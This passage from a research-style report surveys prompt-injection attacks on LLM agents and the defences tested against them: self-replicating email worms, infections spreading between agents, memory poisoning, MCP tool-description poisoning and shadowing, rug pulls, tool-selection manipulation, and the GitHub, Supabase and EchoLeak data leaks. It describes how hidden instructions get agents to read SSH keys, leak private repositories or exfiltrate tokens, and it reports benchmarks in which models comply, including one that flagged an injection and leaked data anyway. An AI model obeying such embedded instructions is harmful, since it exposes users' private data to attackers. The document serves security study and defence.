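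Cohen and colleagues did all of this in a laboratory, with an email program they wrote and messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are public. The main tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, about one in five replies or expanded drafts contained both a copy of the worm and some private data.

Two features of the test helped the worm. Each mailbox held only 101 emails, so 20 emails made up about a fifth of it. The worm also began with a paragraph about Enron, which made it similar to the rest of the mail. The assistant retrieved the worm far less often when it began with a generic greeting instead. In a separate test that put the worm in the context window at every step, it copied itself and leaked data over 90% of the time until about the eleventh recipient.

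*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that "zero click", a term in the worm paper's title, means only that the victim doesn't have to open a link or attachment. The application must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. It treats Morris II as a demonstration that a worm is feasible, not as a case of one spreading on public email systems.

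### Prompt Infection and Corba: spreading between agents

Several agents often share one job, with one reading a document, another querying a database and a third writing code. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether an injection that only the first agent reads could take over the rest. Each infected agent passes on the injection and any data it has collected, until they reach an agent that can send the data out.

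In the simulated applications, built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages. In that setting, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. When all agents saw the full history, an injection that did not copy itself was often better at stealing data from larger groups, because the agents had less to do without the added task of reproducing the text.

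Lee and Tiwari also built a small town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One infected agent out of 50 infected the whole town in about 11 rounds. Each agent chose which memories to retrieve by how recent, relevant and important they were, and a model scored the importance from 1 to 10. The infection scored 1.94 on its own and died out after three rounds. With an added sentence telling the scoring model to give it a 10, it scored 10 every time.

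*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that disables agents without stealing anything. A message makes an agent repeat it continually and pass it to its neighbours, which then do the same. The message can spread to every agent connected to the first, keeping each one too busy to do other work. Because nothing in the message looks harmful, a model trained to refuse harmful requests has little reason to refuse it.

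The Corba attack was tested on groups of agents built with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source toolkits. With GPT-4o-mini, it blocked every agent in groups of three. In groups of ten, it blocked 79% of agents with AutoGen and 92% with Camel. Corba did not always beat an older attack that tells agents to repeat their last action 100 times. In AutoGen groups of five using GPT-3.5 Turbo, Corba blocked 22% of agents and the older attack blocked 74%. But Corba did better in every test where agents could talk only to certain neighbours.

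Neither study involved a deployed product. Later work extended worms to coding assistants. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that persists and spreads through shared code repositories.

### Defences that researchers tested

One obvious remedy is to label text with its source, and Lee and Tiwari tested a simple version on messages between agents. Putting the sending agent's name before each message lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Inserting a special symbol to mark agents' text stopped every attack at first, but the researchers found a way around it that brought the rate back to 76%. Using both methods together blocked every attack they tried, but they had written those attacks by hand and warned that attacks generated by an algorithm might still succeed.

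The security company Forcepoint proposes similar labels for memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a design in which each memory has labels for its source, its risk score and whether the user confirmed it. A new memory that contradicts an existing one would need the user's approval. Labels would help less against the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because those prompts arrive in the field where the user normally types.

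Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o review queries for signs of MINJA. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 malicious queries about patients but none aimed at the shopping or question-answering agents. A general prompt caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. The other *MemPoison* paper (2026), which presents a benchmark, found that defences that check memories before saving them are much weaker against attacks more complex than a single false entry. For instance, an attacker can split the content across several memories that each look harmless.

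Checks that look at a single moment can also miss attacks that build up slowly. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks in which gradual changes and hidden triggers could escape step-by-step checks until they took effect.

There is less evidence for expiry. Dong and colleagues discussed letting old memories fade but did not test it, and noted that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim's query. Expiry should work better against a web page the user read once, because the attacker cannot choose when the user will read it again.

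To detect the Morris II worm, Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for output resembling the input, since a self-copying prompt is designed to repeat itself in the output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. It would not catch a poisoned memory that changes the agent's advice without copying itself.

### Is memory a protocol matter?

None of these attacks depends on MCP or A2A, and four of them (AgentPoison, Morris II, Prompt Infection and Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory) came before both protocols. Developers decide what an agent saves, for how long, and whether users share a store, so they can fix most of these weaknesses without changing a standard.

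MCP is involved when a server provides the memory. Saving a memory is then an ordinary tool call, so the server can check which client is connected but not whether the user or a web page prompted the model to save it. This is the confused deputy problem again. A host could require approval for each save, but the user would then have to spot a false memory among many true ones.

Several agents may also connect to the same memory server, which recreates the shared store that MINJA needs. Such servers have had little public testing. In *I ran 22 memory-poisoning attacks against my AI agents' shared memory* (calasdansketch), a developer reports that two of the 22 attacks succeeded against his own product. Because he chose the attacks himself, this is weak evidence about what others would find. A2A keeps each agent's memory private, though agents can still influence one another through a shared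 conversation context.

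## 2025: instructions hidden in tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an MCP server's operator could hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads before calling any tool. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack "tool poisoning". The attacker no longer has to wait for an agent to open a particular email or web page, but does have to get the user to connect to a malicious server.

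Embrace The Red's *MCP* explains that each time Claude's desktop app starts, it inserts these tool descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't limit the length or content of a description. Each input to a tool has its own description, which can also contain instructions. The user may see only the tool's name and a short summary.

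### A tool that adds two numbers

Invariant Labs built a server with one tool, which adds two numbers and takes a third input called "sidenote". The tool's description begins normally but then includes a claim that the tool will fail unless the model first reads two files on the user's computer and copies their contents into the sidenote. One file lists the user's MCP servers and often contains passwords or access keys for them. The other is an SSH private key, which can let anyone who holds it log in to other machines as the user. The description also includes instructions to explain the mathematics of addition in the meantime and not to mention the files.

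The researchers connected this server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked the agent to add two numbers. The model treated reading the files as a normal step in using the tool. It opened both files and wrote a tool call containing the two numbers and the stolen text. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, even when expanded, so the user could not see the private key. Once the user approved, the server had the key and could return the correct sum.

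The agent read the files using permission the user had given it, so this is another confused deputy attack. The server itself contained no code for breaking into the computer. Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on Cursor but gave no success rate. It argued that the attack would work on any client that does not check or display tool descriptions properly.

Its first remedy was to show users the whole description and mark the parts meant only for the model. That would have exposed the arithmetic tool to anyone who read to the end. But the text on the screen can still differ from what the model receives. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how terminal control codes, which programs use to colour text or move the cursor, can make part of a description invisible. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, did not filter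 out these codes in the version Trail of Bits tested.

### Line jumping

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) uses the term "line jumping" for what others call tool poisoning. The name emphasizes timing, since a tool's description can influence the model before the tool is called and can do harm even if the tool is never called.

In the company's example, a tool's description claims that the user's computer runs an unusual operating system on which every command needs a certain prefix. The operating system does not exist, and the prefix opens the user's home folder to every account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tested added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

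MCP's main safeguard is the user's approval of each call, but by then the attacker's text has already shaped the command the user is asked to approve. Trail of Bits adds that people often use assistants for work they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful addition to a command. Many code editors also let users turn approval off.

A hidden instruction can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives the example of a fake spellchecker whose description tells the model to send it the whole conversation once the words "thank you" appear. A developer who tries the server briefly might notice nothing wrong.

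The remedy for line jumping is to inspect tool descriptions before the model reads them. In July 2025 Trail of Bits released a program for this, described in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). It sits between the host and a server and withholds all the server's tools until the user has reviewed their descriptions, with any terminal control codes made visible. The user still has to judge whether to trust a description, and a false claim about an operating system may look like ordinary technical documentation.

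### Tool shadowing

In tool shadowing, one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs tested this by connecting Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious arithmetic server. The arithmetic tool's description included an instruction to send all emails to an address belonging to the attacker, supposedly for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without Cursor calling the arithmetic tool, so the conversation record showed only calls to the trusted server.

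MCP's separation of servers did not help, because the host had put both servers' descriptions in the same context window.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "shadowing" in another sense, for a malicious tool that masquerades as a legitimate one. A host can stop the simplest version by refusing two tools with the same name. That would not have stopped the email attack, in which the malicious tool had its own name and only mentioned the other tool.

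Invariant Labs recommended stricter boundaries between servers and controls on the data that passes between them. But users connect several servers so that the agent can combine them, for instance to email someone a date from the calendar. A boundary strict enough to stop all influence between servers would also prevent such combinations. Trail of Bits advises disconnecting servers that are not in use, which at least reduces the number of descriptions that can interfere.

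### Rug pulls, pinning and signing

In a rug pull, the server changes a tool's definition after the user has approved it. Willison's example is a tool that looks safe on the first day and is sending the user's access keys to an attacker by the seventh. In 2023, Iqbal and colleagues warned of the same weakness in ChatGPT plugins. If the new definition also shadows a trusted tool, the attacker can take control without the malicious server appearing in the list of calls.

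The standard remedy is pinning. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash of its definition, a short string that changes if even one character of the text changes. The host recomputes the hash each time it loads the tool and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. The Trail of Bits program saves the approved definitions themselves instead of hashes. If a tool's description or inputs change, the program blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

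Pinning guarantees only that the text has not changed, so a description that was malicious when it was pinned stays malicious. Legitimate servers also change their definitions, sometimes often, and users who have to review every change may start to approve them without reading. Trail of Bits suggests that organisations with this problem leave the review to security engineers. Pinning a description also does not control what the tool does, so the operator of a remote server can still change its code, or put hostile text in its results, without changing the definition.

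Under another proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the provider cryptographically signs each tool definition, and the client checks the signature before accepting the tool. This would stop an impostor from publishing a tool under a known company's name or altering the definition on its way to the user. But, as with a signed Agent Card, the signature proves only who signed the text. An attacker can sign a poisoned description with their own key, and a trusted company can sign one that a dishonest employee wrote. According to Trail of Bits, ETDI would also make server and application developers change how they work and manage keys, which MCP did not require of servers in 2025. A later proposal, AttestMCP, would add attestation.

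### Getting the model to choose the attacker's tool

The attacks described so far add a harmful task to the user's request. An attacker can also write a tool description that makes the model prefer their tool to its competitors. The attacker might want the user's data, or just the fee for each call.

An agent with thousands of tools cannot fit all their descriptions into the context window. It typically uses a retriever, a program that finds the *k* descriptions closest in meaning to the request, and the model then picks one of those tools. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that targets both steps. The first part of the malicious tool description resembles requests that users are likely to make, so that the retriever includes the tool, and the second part is written to make the model select it.

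The attacker in this study cannot see the target's tools, retriever, model or users' requests. They build a substitute for each and search for a tool document *d* that maximises

(1/*m*) Σᵢ 𝟙[*E*(*q*ᵢ, Top-*k*(*q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ {*d*})) = *d*]

where *q*₁ to *q*ₘ are practice requests, *D* is the substitute library and *E* the substitute model. The term 𝟙 equals 1 if that model chooses the attacker's tool and 0 if it does not, so the sum gives the share of practice requests that the attacker wins. Because it is hard to optimise the whole description at once, the researchers optimised its two parts separately. In one version, a language model drafts the first part as a summary of what a tool would need to do to answer all the practice requests.

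A tool description written with Llama-3.3-70B as the substitute model got GPT-4o to select the tool 96.43% of the time on a public set of tool-selection tasks. Whether harm follows depends on what the tool does.

*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem without a retriever. It tested five models, which had to choose between one manipulated MCP server and five others that did the same job, in eight categories such as weather and web search. Adding a sentence that called the tool the best in the world made the models choose it 100% of the time in almost all settings. That sentence is easy to spot, so the researchers also had GPT-4o write subtler advertising and refine it over several rounds to look less suspicious. With this advertising, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the manipulated server for 92% of requests on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63% and GPT-4o for 22%. Invented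 expert endorsements worked best overall.

Wang and colleagues calculated the 16.67% baseline rather than measuring it, assuming that a model with six equal options picks each one equally often. Many of their results for a single server were exactly 0% or 100%, so a model's choice may depend on small differences between descriptions or on the order of the list. GPT-4o's 22% is too close to the assumed baseline to show much effect. In a small extra test, six of eight competing servers used manipulative descriptions, and three of the five models chose a plain one every time.

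Software that selects tools for an agent can be just as easy to influence. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a language model shortlisted tools for an agent. The model included a malicious tool in all 39 tasks when the tool's description demanded that it always be selected, but two softer wordings never worked.

Promotional text is hard to catch by scanning descriptions for manipulation, because little in it looks suspicious. When Wang and colleagues asked five language models to flag suspicious descriptions, the models flagged 37.5% of those with the "best tool" sentence, 10% of the unaltered originals, and at most 5% of the refined advertisements. Shi and colleagues tested a detector that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. Set to flag fewer than 1% of harmless descriptions, it missed 85.71% of the malicious ones written with a language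 model's help. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, treats words such as "recommended" and "fastest" as possible manipulation, but honest companies use them too.

### MCPTox and the effect of capability

The first demonstrations of tool poisoning did not show how often it works. In August 2025, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. It has 1,312 test cases, although the paper's counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497. Each case adds one poisoned tool to a server's real ones and gives the agent an ordinary request.

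In the first type of attack, the poisoned tool looks like the one the user needs, such as a clock, and its description contains an instruction to take a harmful step first. In the second, the tool is disguised as a background security check, and its description gives a rule for other actions, such as reading a private key before any file operation. In the third, the description contains an instruction to change an input to a legitimate tool, such as the recipient of an email. The poisoned tool itself never runs, and the test counts an attack as successful if the model calls a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

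On average, the third type worked best, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for the first and 26.7% for the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for the model to detect because the user wanted the call itself.

Among the 20 agents tested, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned description. In tests of harmful requests, a model can recognise the topic, but here the requested actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, are normally harmless.

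The researchers also moved the attack texts from InjecAgent into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox attacks. The InjecAgent texts name a harmful action but not when to perform it. That can be enough in a tool result, where the instruction is the latest thing the model has read, but an instruction in a list of descriptions needs a trigger and a believable reason.

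The paper concludes that more capable models are often more susceptible. Its best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or reason through a problem in writing first.

| Qwen3 model, by number of parameters | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
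| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate by at least 22 percentage points at every size. Size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was the most resistant in both columns, and the largest model was more resistant than the 32-billion one. Comparisons between companies fit the claim even less well. Phi-4, a fairly small model from Microsoft, had a rate of 70.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 34.3%. The data support the narrower conclusion that reasoning made these models more likely to carry out the hidden instructions.

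Starting the hidden instruction with a tag that marked it as important slightly raised the average attack success rate across models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, it cut the success rate of the email-recipient attack from 47.7% to 6.4%. A stock attack phrase in InjecAgent had a similar effect on Claude-2.

### Seven clients compared

MCPTox compares models, but the arithmetic attack also depended on what Cursor showed the user. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. The first was a version of Invariant Labs' arithmetic tool. The second was labeled top priority so that it could log the user's requests and tool calls. The third had the agent create a link that hid the attacker's address, and the fourth had it download and run a script. A "partial" result means the attack ran but with warnings or limits.

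| Client | Reading files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

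The paper gives attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. The 0% does not count Claude Desktop's partial result for logging. Each client faced four attacks, so one more success would raise its rate by 25 percentage points. Cursor and Cline both ran the remote script when explicitly instructed to, so it is hard to say how much the hidden description contributed to those results.

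The researchers also did not isolate the effect of the client from that of the model. Most clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow ran Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used several models under its default setting. The researchers attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusal rather than to any check in the client. Two other results were safe because Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a terminal, where the deceptive link could not appear. The study is good evidence that Cursor's setup at the time was unsafe, but weak evidence for the paper's claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model.

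Its observations of the clients are more useful. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially. Claude Desktop's approval dialog displayed every input, but the user might have to scroll sideways to see all of a long one, and an attacker would put the stolen text in the part that was off screen.

The same paper rates 57 threats to MCP with DREAD, a method that adds up scores for five factors, including potential damage and ease of exploitation. Tool poisoning scores 46.5 out of 50, and preference manipulation scores 10. The researchers assigned the scores themselves and acknowledge that they are subjective, so the scores reflect their priorities rather than measured risk.

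### Tests on newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test in July 2026. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to tools, 11 of them frameworks (software kits for building agents). Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate test server recorded any request that reached the attacker's address.

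Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. In 255 of these 2,113 successes, the planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's address. Most of the others could not have been confirmed this way, because the agent passed the data to a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
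| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These results are evidence against a general rule that more capable models are easier to poison. Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones. The French company Mistral showed the opposite trend, from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think that each company's safety training matters more than a model's size or age. Some models also refused often, which was rare in MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

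DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% here, which shows how much such figures depend on the test. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the tool description as a prompt injection but sent the data anyway.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that relied on the wording of a description generally became weaker or stayed the same. But one attack's success rate rose from 72% to 78% on the newer GPT model, even though it fell from 75% to 38% on the newer Claude. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on average, so a better model may offer little protection against them.

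### Scanning, and who should do it

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that checks descriptions for suspicious patterns, as published guidance recommends. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. In tests on the models themselves, descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs.

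None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. In nine of the 12 setups, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 16.6% for Pydantic AI, because it refuses tools with duplicate names, which blocked some of the scenarios. It was 4.6% for AG2, because AG2 rarely completed the call that would have sent the data out. Neither behaviour was designed as a defence against tool poisoning.

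The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them. The developers of one framework, Haystack, say in their security policy that whoever builds the application is responsible for checking outside input. According to Huang and colleagues, the MCP specification does not require clients to validate the definitions that servers send, so a client can pass a poisoned description to the model without violating the specification.

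## 2025: trusted tools combined to leak data

Checking tool descriptions helps only if one of the user's servers is malicious. In May 2025, a month after demonstrating tool poisoning, Invariant Labs showed that an agent could leak private data even when its only MCP server was GitHub's official one, working as designed. Everything the tools return goes into one context window, and the agent acts on all of it with the same permissions.

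### GitHub: from a public issue to a public pull request

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Any GitHub user can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with repositories using the user's access token, which usually covers the private ones too.

In the demonstration described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the user had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository, part of which Willison quotes in his own *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In the issue, the attacker praised the project, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and asked for the README files of all the author's repositories to be read as the first step in fixing this.

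The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, opened the private repositories, and wrote about the user in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files. The pull request was public because the game's repository was public. It contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

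GitHub's server received a valid token and well-formed requests at every step, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, but the user would have to create a new token for each job. Invariant Labs suggested a rule in the agent's software that allows only one repository per session. This rule would also have prevented the leak, but it blocks any task that involves two repositories. It also does not cover other tools, so an agent could still read one private repository and email the contents to someone.

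### Supabase: a leak that stays inside the database

Two months later, researchers at General Analysis described a similar attack on Supabase, a database service. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises their scenario, in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an instruction to copy a table of access tokens into the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the tokens in their own ticket.

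A rule against contacting unknown web addresses would not have prevented the leak, since the agent wrote only to the database it was meant to use. The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see, but the agent was logged in with a role exempt from those limits.

Supabase recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the company replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the problem was not specific to the protocol. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in them, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent to a live application's data, and it considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

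### EchoLeak: an email to a Copilot user

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data without MCP or a tool for sending messages. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, it retrieves that email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put sensitive details into an image address in its answer, and the employee's app sends those details out when it tries to load the image.

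Rehberger had used the same kind of image leak against ChatGPT in 2023, and Microsoft had defences against it. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email was worded as a request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The app also blocked images from unapproved sites, so the attack used an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the attacker's address for it.

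Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

EchoLeak showed that an outsider could reach a company's internal files with one email, despite several defences designed to stop this. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but that is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's 2023 demonstration, in which ChatGPT leaked an email from a Gmail account. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

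A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the visit. The flaw was fixed in August 2025.

### The lethal trifecta

The GitHub, Supabase and Copilot attacks all depended on the agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) describes this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

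| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Private repositories | Issue on a public repository | Pull request on the same repository |
| Supabase MCP | Table of access tokens | Support ticket | New message in the ticket |
| EchoLeak | Company emails and files | Email from outside | Image address in the answer |

Willison lists 14 earlier cases in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Users who combine MCP servers themselves have no vendor to do this, and nearly any tool that can make a web request can send data out. Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

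An agent that lacks any one of the three capabilities can't leak private data to an outsider in this way. An injected instruction could still make it do damage that doesn't require sending data out, such as deleting files or saving a false memory. Even an agent with all three won't necessarily obey the attacker, because that depends partly on the model.

### Parasitic toolchains

GitHub's and Supabase's servers each supplied all three capabilities. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which separate, honest servers supply them. In what the paper calls a parasitic toolchain attack, the agent uses one tool to fetch a page containing the attacker's text, a second to read private data and a third to send that data out. The attacker controls none of the servers and doesn't need to know which files the user has.

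The researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. An initial analysis of the tools' descriptions flagged 5,666 as potentially risky. They then had Cursor run tools to test what they could do, using planted data where possible, and three reviewers checked the results. This confirmed 1,062 risky tools, or 8.7% of the total. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, and a few could do more than one. Only two servers had all three capabilities. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or access keys that were hard to obtain.

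Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains from popular tools and tested each one ten times in Cursor, with approvals turned off. In each run, the user asked the agent to fetch a page the attacker had written. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. A chain that combined a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked in eight of its ten runs. The chain that never leaked required the agent to send out work plans as the name of a folder in a music catalogue. The researchers concluded that a model is more likely to combine tools whose functions are related.

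They also tested the web, file and Gmail chain with named models in up to five clients, using three differently worded injections. The totals across clients and wordings were:

| Model | Runs that leaked data |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |

The choice of model mattered most, although nine of GPT-4.1's 12 leaks occurred in one client, Codex. The two zero-leak results are encouraging, but each comes from only 75 runs, so the true leak rate could still be nearly 4%.

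Approving each call by hand would have given users a chance to stop these leaks. But Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let the agent run without asking for approval.

### How risk grows with the number of servers

Pynt (2025), a company that sells security software, examined 281 popular MCP servers. It reported a 9% "exploitation risk" for an agent with one server and 92% for an agent with ten. If each server independently carried a 9% risk, the figure for ten would be 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, so Pynt must have used a different calculation.

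Pynt looked for two traits, whether a server accepts input from untrusted sources and whether it has a sensitive capability, such as running code or reading files. It found the first in 13% of servers, the second in 72% and both in 9%, and classed a server with both as high risk. In a group of servers, the traits can come from different members. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article about the study, notes that Pynt did not disclose its formula, but this one reproduces all the published figures for *n* servers:

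1 − 0.78^*n* − 0.19^*n* + 0.06^*n*

The formula gives the chance that *n* servers picked at random include at least one with each trait. The share of servers that don't accept untrusted input is 0.78, the share without a sensitive capability is 0.19, and the share with neither trait is 0.06. The last term adds back the chance that no server has either trait, which the previous two terms both subtract.

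Those shares are right only if the 13% and 72% exclude servers with both traits. Pynt's wording suggests that both figures include those servers, since it says 72% of servers had "at least one sensitive capability". In that case the shares should be 0.87, 0.28 and 0.24, and the risk grows more slowly.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | If 13% and 72% include servers with both traits | If each server has an independent 9% risk |
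|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 61% |

Both versions give the share of random server combinations in which an attack might be possible, not the probability that an attack succeeds, and people don't choose their servers at random. Pynt observed working attacks, including one in which a crafted email led an agent to run code, but these don't show how often attacks succeed.

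The result also depends heavily on what counts as risky. If all three parts of the trifecta are required, the same kind of calculation with Zhao and colleagues' server counts gives about 4% for five servers and 21% for ten. These figures are probably too low for many users, because the census missed some tools and the host often has its own tools for reading files or browsing the web. Still, risk rises with the number of servers under every definition. In Pynt's model, untrusted input is the less common trait, so disconnecting servers that read text from outsiders lowers the risk most.

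Another widely repeated figure is a 78.3% attack success rate for an agent with five servers. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) attributes it to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, and links to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10* (2026), which credits Unit 42 without naming a report. The figure almost certainly comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which reports the same rate for five servers. In that test, the attacker controlled one of the servers. The success rate was 47.8% when that was the only server and 78.3% when there were four others, so the figure does not measure the risk of combining honest servers.

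### What a protocol could do

In the GitHub case, the server could determine that a stranger had written the issue and that the other repositories were private. The host could not reliably determine either fact unless the server supplied it. A protocol could require servers to label each result with who wrote it and who may see it. The host could then block a public pull request, or require the user's approval first, if the agent had read both a stranger's text and private data.

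Reddy and Gujral propose something similar for Copilot, with tags around outside content and access rules based on where content came from. The model may ignore the tags, so the host's code has to enforce the rules. But a tool call doesn't show which text prompted it. Unless the host separates data from control, as some research systems do, it has to treat every call after the model reads outside content as possibly influenced by it, which may interrupt a lot of harmless work.

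Maloyan and Namiot found that MCP's first version did not track the origin of content in the context window or define isolation between servers. The authorisation changes in the next four versions, which Dhamsania lists up to July 2026, govern who can connect to a server and with which token. Neither these changes nor A2A's signed Agent Cards let the host identify who wrote the text it gets back.

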